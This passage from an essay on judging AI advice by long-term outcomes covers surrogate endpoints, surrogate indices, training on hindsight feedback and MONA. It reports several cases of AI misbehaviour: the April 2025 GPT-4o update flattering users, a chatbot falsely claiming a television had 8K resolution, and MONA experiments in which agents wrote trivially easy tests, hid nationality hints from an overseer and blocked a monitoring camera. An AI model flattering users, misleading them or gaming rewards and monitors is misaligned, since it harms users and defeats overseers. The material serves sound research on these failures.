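In 1989, the year the trial's organisers stopped giving patients the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid proxy in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once you know how the proxy has turned out, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell you nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

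Roughly speaking, the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the proxy. An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose that half of 1,000 untreated patients have extra heartbeats, and a drug reduces this to a tenth:

| | With extra beats | Without extra beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 patients, 10% die | 500 patients, 2% die | 60 |
| Drug that only suppresses the beats | 100 patients, 10% die | 900 patients, 2% die | 28 |
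| Drug that also adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 100 patients, 15% die | 900 patients, 7% die | 78 |

In every row, patients with extra beats are more likely to die, and both drugs make extra beats much rarer. But the second drug kills more people than it saves. It violates Prentice's condition because a patient without extra beats has a 7% risk of death on the drug and a 2% risk off it. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs to illustrate this "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the proxy but makes the outcome worse, even though a better proxy goes with a better outcome.

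The paradox can arise even if the treatment has no side effects. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this might happen to a subscription service. Suppose half of its users are loyal. They use the service for 10 hours a month, and 2% of them cancel. The other half are wavering. They use it for 5 hours, and 40% of them cancel. A redesign raises the loyal users' time to 12 hours, and still only 2% of them cancel. It lowers the wavering users' time to 4 hours, and 50% of them now cancel. Average use has risen from 7.5 to 8 hours, but cancellations have also risen, from 21% to 26%. The redesign affected cancellations only through the time people spent, but average use doesn't show which users spent more time and which spent less.

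Prentice's condition is hard to use because checking it for a new treatment requires data on the treatment, the proxy and the long-term outcome for the same people. Once you have the long-term outcome, you no longer need the proxy. A guideline on reporting medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

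### Combining several early measures

If one early measure misses part of a treatment's effect, several may miss less of it. This is the idea behind the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for job training and education. It works like this:

1. Find old data that record both the early measures and the long-term outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures. These data don't have to include the new treatment.
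2. Run a new experiment, wait only for the early measures, and use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average prediction for the treatment group.

Suppose old school records show that each extra point in maths goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that they raise the graduation rate by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

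The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. First, the groups in the new experiment must be alike on average before treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. Third, they must predict the outcome in the same way in the old data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability and note that earlier writers rarely stated it.

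They tested the method on a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. Researchers had followed participants in Riverside for nine years, and over that period the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues pretended not to know this. They fitted a model to 13,725 people in three other places and used it to predict the Riverside result from early data alone, including earnings and welfare payments as well as employment:

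| Early data used | Estimate if the early effect on employment simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme got people into work quickly, but their advantage shrank over the years. Assuming that the 18-month effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%, whereas the index's estimate was very close.

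This result is impressive, but the forecast was a little easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, so about 2 of the 6.1 points had already been observed and only the other 4 were forecast. The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. People in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, a small gap but too large to attribute to chance. An evaluator who had stopped after three months would have predicted almost no benefit, and only the nine-year data could show that 18 months was long enough.

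Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that evaluators of later job programmes can reuse one. That seems sensible for job programmes, but results don't always carry over to new groups, even in medicine. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overreacted to the heart trial by applying its result to patients with quite different heart problems.

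### An effect can outlast its proxy

A proxy can also miss a lasting benefit. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (2011), Chetty and other colleagues studied 11,571 children in Tennessee whose schools had randomly assigned them to classrooms between kindergarten and third grade. They linked the children to administrative records of their adult lives.

Children in better classrooms, as measured by their classmates' test scores at the end of the year, scored higher on tests themselves. This advantage faded in later grades, and an evaluator who looked only at those later tests would have concluded that the classroom no longer mattered. But at 27, these children were earning more. The study suggests that this was because their gains in other skills, such as effort and initiative, had lasted.

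This result is about the overall quality of a classroom. For class size alone, Chetty and colleagues found no significant effect on earnings at 27, though the estimate was imprecise. The classroom-quality result still shows that a later proxy isn't necessarily a better one, because scores at the end of kindergarten were a better guide to the effect on earnings than scores several years later. Similarly, the British advice trial found almost no difference in well-being after a few weeks, but that doesn't rule out a difference in people's lives ten years later.

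### What online platforms have found

Large online platforms have a lot of experience with proxies, since each runs at least 10,000 experiments a year and most of these are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They mostly agreed that changes rarely look good in the short run and turn out bad in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months of data in 95% of 200 experiments.

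This is encouraging if you only need to know whether a change is good or bad, but the experts were less confident about the size of effects. In the job example, the benefit of answering "go" has to be weighed against systematic effects that might be as bad as −0.5, so an estimate with the right sign but twice the right size could still lead to the wrong answer.

Short-term effects sometimes reverse, however. Facebook showed a random group of users more clickbait by switching off the parts of its ranking system that limited it. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had overtaken the comparison group's.

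Reversals may be more common than the experts think, because platforms tend to stop experiments that start very badly and so seldom find out how they would have ended. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and they list situations in which the short-run version of an outcome is a poor guide to the long-run one, including new products and rare, one-time events. They have travel bookings in mind, but the problem is probably worse for moving to another city for a job, which is much rarer.

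A more basic problem is that these platforms want to predict whether people will keep using them. For an AI adviser, even a perfect forecast of continued use would be only another proxy for how well its advice worked out. Someone might come back every day because he can no longer decide anything alone, and the woman with the job offer might never come back because good advice left her with nothing more to ask.

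### Ratings under pressure

AI developers use several kinds of proxies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's own: scores on test questions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. For code, an evaluator can check whether a program passes its tests, or how soon somebody edits it. The slower patch for the hospital's booking program passes every test because nobody wrote a test for how much of the patients' time it takes.

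Developers also train systems to score well on some of these measures, which can break the link between a measure and the outcome it was supposed to indicate. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. An expert at the platforms' workshop gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but this would do very little for activity on day 60.

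Here is how this could happen with ratings. Suppose the rating of an answer is b + f, where b is how much it will help the user and f is how much it flatters her. Suppose also that flattery does some harm later, so that the eventual outcome is b − 0.5f. If b and f vary independently from one answer to the next, then each extra point of rating goes with an average change in the outcome of

(variance of b − 0.5 × variance of f) / (variance of b + variance of f)

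At first, answers differ mainly in how helpful they are, with a variance of 1 for helpfulness (b) and 0.25 for flattery (f). Each extra point of rating is then associated with 0.7 points more benefit, so the rating is a good proxy. But as a developer trains the system to get high ratings, the system may produce new and stronger kinds of flattery. If the variance of f rises to 4, each extra point of rating is associated with 0.2 points less benefit. This reversal happens because the range of answers has changed, even though users rate answers as before and the old data supporting the proxy were accurate.

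Athey and colleagues recommend using several short-term measures at once, which makes it harder to raise them without improving the long-term outcome. In their example, an advertiser learns from informative advertisements that clicks lead to purchases, then switches to clickbait, which raises clicks but not purchases. The advertiser will probably notice the problem if it also measures how long people stay on the website. But a system optimized strongly enough for both measures might keep people on the website without selling them anything.

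### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so we can't be sure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

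Before the release, the update's scores on test questions were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It chose to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

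In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may well help, but a longer horizon wasn't necessary to catch this problem, because the proxies had failed to measure behaviour that people could already see. Testers had noticed something before the release, and OpenAI could see within two days that the behaviour was wrong. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, but it has since said that it would add one.

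### Measures that look further ahead

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, recommends asking willing users how things went days or weeks later. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate systems, and would train on them only after checking that they were valid. The paper also suggests using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and testing whether repeated conversations leave people with more regrets or make them more dependent on the assistant.

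The order it proposes makes sense. Once a developer trains a system on a short-term measure, the system starts to change how that measure relates to the long-term outcome, so it is better to study the relationship before training.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that shows one way to time such questions. For example, an emailed booking confirmation can prompt the follow-up to a conversation about a holiday. The extension recorded 182 conversations and got follow-up answers about 71 of them. People said they changed their ratings because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again, not just because time had passed.

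This measure is still a proxy, and it can miss people who ignore the advice, because they may never book anything and the extension may then never ask them about it. A booking also doesn't show that the conversation caused it, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out.

Early ratings can also be too high or too low. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may overrate a new AI tool because it is new. It also describes a study in which people found a tool even more useful after they had got used to it and adapted it to their needs. An evaluator therefore can't correct for novelty by subtracting a fixed amount from every early score.

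### Old data for a new technology

To check a proxy for an outcome twenty years away, you need people whose early measures were recorded at least twenty years ago. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no rating of its answers is much more than four years old. Most of those ratings are for models that have since been replaced, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that even on ordinary platforms, proxies go out of date as products change.

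The evaluator can do better by starting from what people do after they get advice. If an assistant persuades a man to give up smoking, the evaluator doesn't have to wait thirty years to learn whether that was good for him, because doctors have already studied people who quit. Not smoking for a year is a good proxy for better health, whoever persuaded him. Similarly, the evaluator only needs to find out which fund a person chose, because the cost of a high fund fee over 30 years is already known.

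For the woman with the job offer, an evaluator could look for surveys of people who moved for work in 2006. If the surveys recorded income and contentment after one year and again after twenty, the evaluator could use them to build a surrogate index and apply it to people who move on an AI's advice today.

The index might fail because people who moved in 2006 decided to do so on their own. Someone who moves only because an assistant encouraged her may be less suited to moving, even if she is just as content after a year. The next twenty years may also be very different from the last twenty, partly because of AI. An early promotion was a good sign in 2006, but it will mean much less if AI systems take over the profession. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with hidden differences between people, but no adjustment can supply data from a future labour market.

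Advice might also affect her in ways the early measures don't record. She might get used to asking the assistant about every decision, and a survey from 2006 has no question about that. Athey and colleagues show that if the other assumptions hold and the part of the effect that bypasses the early measures is at most c in size, the index is wrong by at most c. Suppose the index gives "go" an advantage of 0.3. If dependence and everything else it misses could add or subtract at most 0.1, the true advantage is between 0.2 and 0.4, and "go" is the better answer. If they could add or subtract 0.5, the range is −0.2 to 0.8, and the evaluator doesn't know which answer is better. The evaluator has to judge how large c might be, because the old data can't determine it.

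A few long experiments make it easier to judge whether a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that platforms can learn an immense amount from even a handful of such experiments. A developer could check now whether ratings from the first minute predict what people think after a year, and whether their opinions after a year predict how they are doing after four years. The developer would still have to assume that the pattern continues for the next sixteen years.

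The closest thing to old data on effects over centuries is the economic history of places such as the African countries that lost people to the slave trade. Finding a proxy for the long-run effects of more uniform opinions, for example, would require data on many societies whose opinions had converged to different degrees, and on how each fared for centuries afterwards. There are few such societies, none of them had AI, and the statistical problems that Conley and Kelly found in persistence studies would arise here too.

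## Can AI systems be trained on later outcomes instead of immediate ratings?

Developers use ratings to change AI systems as well as to judge them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

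If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

These comparisons contain forecasts, which the answers being compared can distort. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a training method that models human feedback as a judgment about what lies ahead and what would have happened otherwise. But if an answer assures the woman with the job offer that firms like this almost never fold, she will probably prefer it, and training will make such assurances more common.

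### Rating the outcome

Liang and colleagues call the value a user expects after a conversation its foresight value. The conversation's hindsight value is also an expected value, but it comes from a separate model of the world, whose assumptions the conversation cannot change. The user's beliefs still affect what she does next, but not the model's estimate of how well that action will turn out.

In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told him that the cheapest one had it, although its product data didn't specify the resolution. He bought it for $1,010. The foresight value of that conversation is high because he thinks he has found a bargain, but the hindsight value depends on whether the television has 8K resolution.

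Their training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. A simulated customer talks to two chatbots and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as the world model works out what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs.
3. The simulated customer sees this outcome and picks the chatbot that gave better service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on thousands of these choices.

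Liang and colleagues tested this on small open models from 2023 and 2024, using a larger model to simulate both the customer and the world. In one comparison, training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, worse than the 0 customers would have got by buying nothing. Training on feedback given after the simulated outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. This hindsight training, done only on shopping conversations, also raised one model's accuracy on unrelated tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

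They then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Each person had one imaginary shopping task, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. Returning it counted as regret.

| | Chatbot that learned from immediate ratings | Chatbot that learned from hindsight |
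|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had walked out of the shop.

The models were small, though, and the outcome was a single purchase that cost nobody any money. The median participant finished the session in under five minutes. More importantly, the television's resolution was already fixed when the chatbot described it, so the outcome was a hidden fact rather than a future event, such as whether the woman's new firm folds, which nobody can look up in advance.

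Hindsight also corrects only the errors that the rater gets to see. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings named one for $950 as the only suitable option, without mentioning another for $770. The customer bought the first one and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain.

### When nobody can check the simulator

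Liang and colleagues accept that the world model will make mistakes. They argue that these mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people. When they used a smaller, less accurate world model, true utility still reached 0.12.

This works well for fixed facts, but for advice about the future, the simulator has to predict how moving compares with staying, and a mistake in that prediction favours one of the answers. Suppose it overestimates the value of moving by 2 units. Everyone who would be less than 2 units better off at home then appears to benefit from moving, so training teaches the system to tell them to go. More simulations won't help, because each one contains the same mistake.

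Simulating further ahead, like better forecasting, doesn't remove the evaluator's cluelessness about the distant future. But a simulator can show a rater possibilities she overlooked, such as the firm going out of business, and its output isn't aimed at pleasing her.

More recent work has mostly improved simulations of conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards an answer according to simulated later turns of the same conversation, and limits the number of turns to save computation. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent through complete conversations with a simulated user that stays fixed throughout.

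In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict several possible reactions to an action, along with their probabilities and consequences. To create its training data, they repeated each action 50 times from the same saved point. In their example, a seller could ask for $90, which the buyer accepts with a probability of 0.6, or $80, which the buyer accepts with a probability of 0.9. The expected revenues are $54 and $72, so the seller should ask for $80. A simulator that predicted only the most likely reaction would expect the buyer to accept either price and would recommend $90.

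The acting system uses these predictions to choose an action, not as training rewards, and it did better than other methods on 13 of 15 measures. But other AI models simulated the people in these tests, and the "final" outcome came at the end of the interaction, so the results don't show that the predictions would hold for real people a year later.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACER* that simulated users often give plausible replies without reproducing how real conversations turn out. They trained a simulator to match real dialogues, and people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones did little better than chance. This approach needs records of how conversations turned out. A shop has such records for its sales chats, but nobody has them for how AI career advice turned out over twenty years.

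Rewarding a simulator for seeming accurate can make it vague. In *OdysSim* (2026), an AI judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the simulator could raise its score by giving short, generic replies with fewer checkable claims. A simulator of someone's next ten years could likewise avoid mistakes by predicting only that she will have some good times and some hard ones.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes, as a better test, checking whether an improved simulation changes an agent's choices and whether those changes lead to better results in the real world. Testing a simulation that covers ten years this way means waiting ten years for the results.

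### Learning from what really happened

Real outcomes avoid these problems but arrive late. *ReLiveGym* (2026) shortens the wait by replaying weeks of recorded events. After each simulated day, the agent's memory receives a summary of its earlier commitments and how things turned out. This suits an agent that predicts events or raises alarms better than it suits an adviser, because a recording can't show how someone would have lived after different advice.

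An adviser's developer would therefore have to ask people later. But if a user has 100 conversations with an assistant in a month and then reports that the month went badly, the developer may not know which answers training should discourage. *Position* describes three ways around this credit-assignment problem, each requiring more resources than the last. A developer could score single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's side. It could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Or it could collect the later outcomes and use them to compare whole conversations directly.

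The first two still need long-term data to validate their scores or predictions. Denton and colleagues point out that such evidence usually appears after a model is developed and rarely affects its training objectives. Asking people for this data also raises privacy concerns, so *Position* calls for voluntary participation and minimal data collection. But volunteers may not be typical, and a system trained on their outcomes would also advise everyone else.

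### Discounting as a hidden horizon

A developer who collects real outcomes has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping does limited damage if the discount factor γ is below 1. If feedback covers the first n days, and a day is worth between r_min and r_max to the user, the comparison between two systems is wrong by at most

γⁿ(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with enough days, the user's choice gets arbitrarily close to the one she would make after seeing everything.

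Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day and each day is worth between 0 and 1, so an endless series of perfect days has a discounted total of 100. After 30 days of feedback, the estimate of the total could still be off by as much as 74, and after a year by at most 2.6. If every day is worth the same, the first 30 days contain 26% of the discounted total and the first year contains 97%.

So choosing γ implicitly sets a horizon. With a γ of 0.99 per day, a good day ten years from now counts for about 10⁻¹⁶ as much as a good day today, so whether the woman is glad in ten years that she moved would have no noticeable influence on training. To give that day half the weight of today, the developer would need a γ of about 0.9998. The first year would then account for only 7% of the total weight, and covering 97% would take about fifty years. Without discounting, the theorem gives no guarantee,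 however long the developer waits.

The discount factor γ in a training run may not refer to days. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each step is a token (a word or part of a word) and the sum of discounted rewards stops at the end of the answer. A γ below 1 therefore gives less weight to the end of the answer than to its beginning. The paper adds a state after the last token to represent the answer's physical or social consequences.

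Discounting has been criticized on ethical grounds since at least 1928, when the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Future pleasure and pain are as real as present pleasure and pain. A discount factor of 0.99 a day is very hard to defend, because it would make one person's broken leg today outweigh the broken legs of 39 people a year from now.

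A developer can agree with Ramsey and still discount later outcomes during training, for example because the difference an answer makes may not last. In the earlier example, events that would end the answer's effect on how the woman lives happened at a rate of 0.2 a year, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.9995 a day. This γ gives later days less weight only because the answer is less likely to matter by then.

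Another reason is noise. Suppose an answer provides a benefit of 1 unit in the first month and half as much in each month after that as in the month before, while unrelated events change each month's outcome by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The total benefit is 1.5 over the first two months and about 2 over a full year, but the standard deviation of the total noise rises from about 14 to about 35. A developer who counts the whole year instead of the first two months therefore needs more than three times as many conversations to detect the benefit equally well.

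Reducing noise is a good reason to train on the first two months of outcomes, but it doesn't make the later months less important. A developer who discounts later outcomes only to reduce noise should still judge the finished system without discounting. Training on early outcomes also fails for advice that makes things worse at first and better later, as advice to move to a new city often does.

### Approval without outcomes

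Setting the discount factor γ to zero leaves only the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues do this in MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They add an overseer's approval to that reward, so all the foresight has to come from the overseer rather than from later outcomes.

They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want if they understood it. They are most worried about hacks that take several steps, since an early step can look harmless while setting up a later one. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

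- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. MONA earned a lower reward but produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide hints about nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
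- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, under a camera that ended the task when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

The two methods used the same rewards, and the overseer didn't have to spot the cheating. MONA worked because it never rewarded the first step for the results of the second.

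This works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on a simulation: a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the reward depended on the result. The hints about nationality came back, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy.

Hindsight simulation could have the same problem. A chatbot can't change how the world model represents a television, but the simulated customer reads what the chatbot writes. The chatbot might learn phrases that steer simulated customers to good choices but don't help real ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think approval based on foresight will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

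But MONA doesn't solve the problem hindsight simulation was meant to solve, because a flattering answer is a single-step hack that the overseer may fall for. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining MONA with better ways of checking individual actions.

MONA may also make a system less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system that learned from approval would have been unlikely to discover it. Missing such strategies may be acceptable in a field where nobody can tell brilliant ones from disastrous ones. However, in January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

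The overseer's judgment is expensive, so a developer would want to automate it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with the boxes. In the original data, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath's best automated overseer also prevented all hacking, but the agent did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. The gap is probably due to too little training, since Heath's run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million.

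For long-run effects, the main weakness of MONA is that the overseer never learns from the results of the system's own actions. If she thinks that 30% of young firms fold when the real figure is 60%, she will keep approving "go". She can still learn the real figure from studies of other people who moved, because MONA excludes only the consequences of the system's own actions. For effects a century away, she has no comparable evidence, so training passes on whatever she believes.

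### Training needs a ranking

The reward is a number, whether it comes from a rating, a simulation or an overseer. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so rewards can't represent two answers as incomparable. The usual comparison data don't even allow ties, since each pair consists of a winner and a loser.

In the job example, the expected advantage of "go" ranged from −0.18 to +0.62 once the evaluator included systematic long-run effects, and maximality permitted both answers. To train on this pair, the developer has to pick a number d from the range. The equations that Liang and colleagues use imply that training, if it fully succeeds, multiplies the odds of "go" by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the system's behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the system starts by giving each answer half the time, the results are:

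| Advantage of "go" that the developer picks | How often the system then answers "go" |
|---|---|
| −0.18 | 14% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +0.22 (the midpoint) | 90% |
| +0.62 | 99.8% |

The evidence allows every row. A choice that looks like a technical detail could decide what a hundred million people hear.

Some training methods also discard the size of the difference. *MIMESIS* samples a group of conversations and rescales their rewards relative to one another. In the standard form of this method, the developer subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. A group of two conversations with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 then gets −1 and +1, as it would with rewards of 0 and 10.

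The developer could leave incomparable pairs out of the training data. The system's answers would then depend on its earlier training and what it had learned from similar questions, so it would still tell some people to go and others to stay, in a proportion nobody had chosen. Or the developer could train it to explain both sides and let the woman decide. That may well be the best answer, but the developer would have to rank it above "go" and "stay" in training, and an assistant that leaves decisions to its users also has long-run effects.

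Pham and colleagues' system predicts several kinds of outcome separately. It first removes actions that break its constraints, then rejects a remaining action only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This rule resembles maximality and often leaves more than one action, so the system still has to choose among them.

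## Does cluelessness favour judging AI outputs by rules instead of outcomes?

An evaluator who can't rank two answers by their consequences might check whether each one follows the rules. Suppose the system tells the woman that firms like this one almost never fail, although three in ten do according to its own data. The evaluator can mark the answer down for dishonesty without knowing whether she moved or how her life went. The evaluator can also tell immediately if an answer keeps pressing her after she has made up her mind, or skips a question that any competent careers adviser would ask.

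People can check whether AI outputs follow rules like these on a large scale, without waiting years to see the outcomes. *SpecEval* (2025) used a language model to judge how well answers from 16 models followed their developers' published principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's principles, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's, with lower scores in areas such as avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now out of date, and the main results come from models judging their own answers, which is a generous way to score them.

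Outsiders can do this kind of checking too. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* lists easier third-party evaluation as one reason for developers to publish how they want their models to behave. A journalist can show that an answer was false, but can't survey a company's users for a decade. A rule against flattery, with a test for it, might also have stopped the release of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

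### Rules as a way to get good outcomes

Some people value honesty because it leads to better results. Others think a lie is wrong even when it would do more good than the truth. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, state the difference mathematically. Rule consequentialists compare policies, where a policy says how to act in every situation, and choose the one with the highest expected value of

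Σ γᵗ v(sₜ₊₁), from t = 0 to ∞

Here v is how good the state of the world is, and γ is the discount factor. People who value a rule in itself exclude every policy that breaks it before comparing the rest.

The sum has no last term, so if γ is 1, a rule consequentialist has to count the same endless future as someone who evaluates each answer separately.

Card and Smith mention the common arguments that individuals are bad at working out the best action in each new situation, and that rules improve coordination and incentives. The first argument works only if the rule has a better track record than people's own judgment. Neither has a track record on effects a century away, so the argument doesn't resolve cluelessness about those effects.

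Cluelessness comes from systematic effects, and following a rule has those just as giving a single answer does. Rules do help with chance effects, which average out over many cases, as Burch-Brown's point about types of action implies, but chance effects already cancel in expectation for a single answer.

Suppose a developer is considering a rule that the assistant must set out the options and never recommend one. The rule reduces the foreseeable benefit of each answer by 0.1 units, because some people then choose badly. It might also keep people in the habit of thinking for themselves, or leave them worried and alone with decisions they can't handle. If the evaluator's expected values for these effects range from −0.2 to +0.5, the total ranges from −0.3 to +0.4. Under maximality, the developer may therefore either adopt or reject the rule, just as the evaluator could choose either "go" or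 "stay".

Evidence from past practice could narrow that range. People have advised each other throughout history, and they have often seen clients lose money or patients stop believing doctors after an adviser lied. These cases are good evidence that honesty leads to better outcomes over years and decades.

We have much less evidence about the effects of rules over centuries. Nobody can compare our history with one in which people cared less about the truth, and some old rules may have lasted only because they suited whoever enforced them. Nunn's work on the slave trade suggests that mass kidnapping did harm for centuries, which is some evidence for a rule against kidnapping, but a similar study of frank career advice is hard to imagine.

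The evidence also comes from people advising other people. Some of it should carry over to AI, since a false statement about how often firms fail will mislead the person being advised whether a human or an AI makes it. Other rules exist because of human weaknesses and may not carry over. For example, many doctors won't treat their own families because affection clouds their judgment, a reason that doesn't apply to an AI system because it has no family.

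An assistant that advises many people may also have effects that no human adviser's record could have revealed. For example, if it always recommends the cautious option when in doubt, there may be noticeably fewer new firms.

### Does a rule against causing harm forbid everything?

People who value rules for their own sake don't need that record. A familiar rule of this kind is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But MacAskill and Mogensen argue that cluelessness is an even bigger problem for this view than for consequentialism.

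They ask you to imagine a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake it and the dice come up below average, you save someone's life. If they come up average or above, you kill someone. Either way, you get a dollar. Most people who think killing is worse than letting die would say you shouldn't shake the box, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of taking one.

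Driving to the supermarket is rather like shaking the box. Slightly condensed, the argument runs as follows:

1. The drive changes who is conceived, and those people will go on to harm some people and help others. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal one. Different motorists will have different accidents, so the drive causes some deaths and prevents others.
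2. You have no more reason to expect distant harms if you drive than if you sit still. The same goes for benefits.
3. If you drive, you cause the harms that follow. If you sit still, you merely allow them. Causing harm is worse, which counts in favour of sitting still.
4. The benefits don't restore the balance. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug and can either save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, so doing good yourself has no special importance.
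5. These distant effects are far larger than anything you can foresee, including the milk you bring home.
6. So you should do as little as possible.

Some numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose that 100 deaths and 100 rescues follow whatever you do, though they happen to different people. Count a death you cause as −2, a death you allow as −1, and a rescue as +1 in both cases. If the milk is worth 0.001, the totals are

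Driving: 100 − 200 + 0.001 = −99.999

Sitting still: 100 − 100 = 0

Driving to save a child's life would only raise the first total to about −99. A consequentialist who counts every death as −1 would drive to the shop, because driving scores 0.001 and sitting still scores 0.

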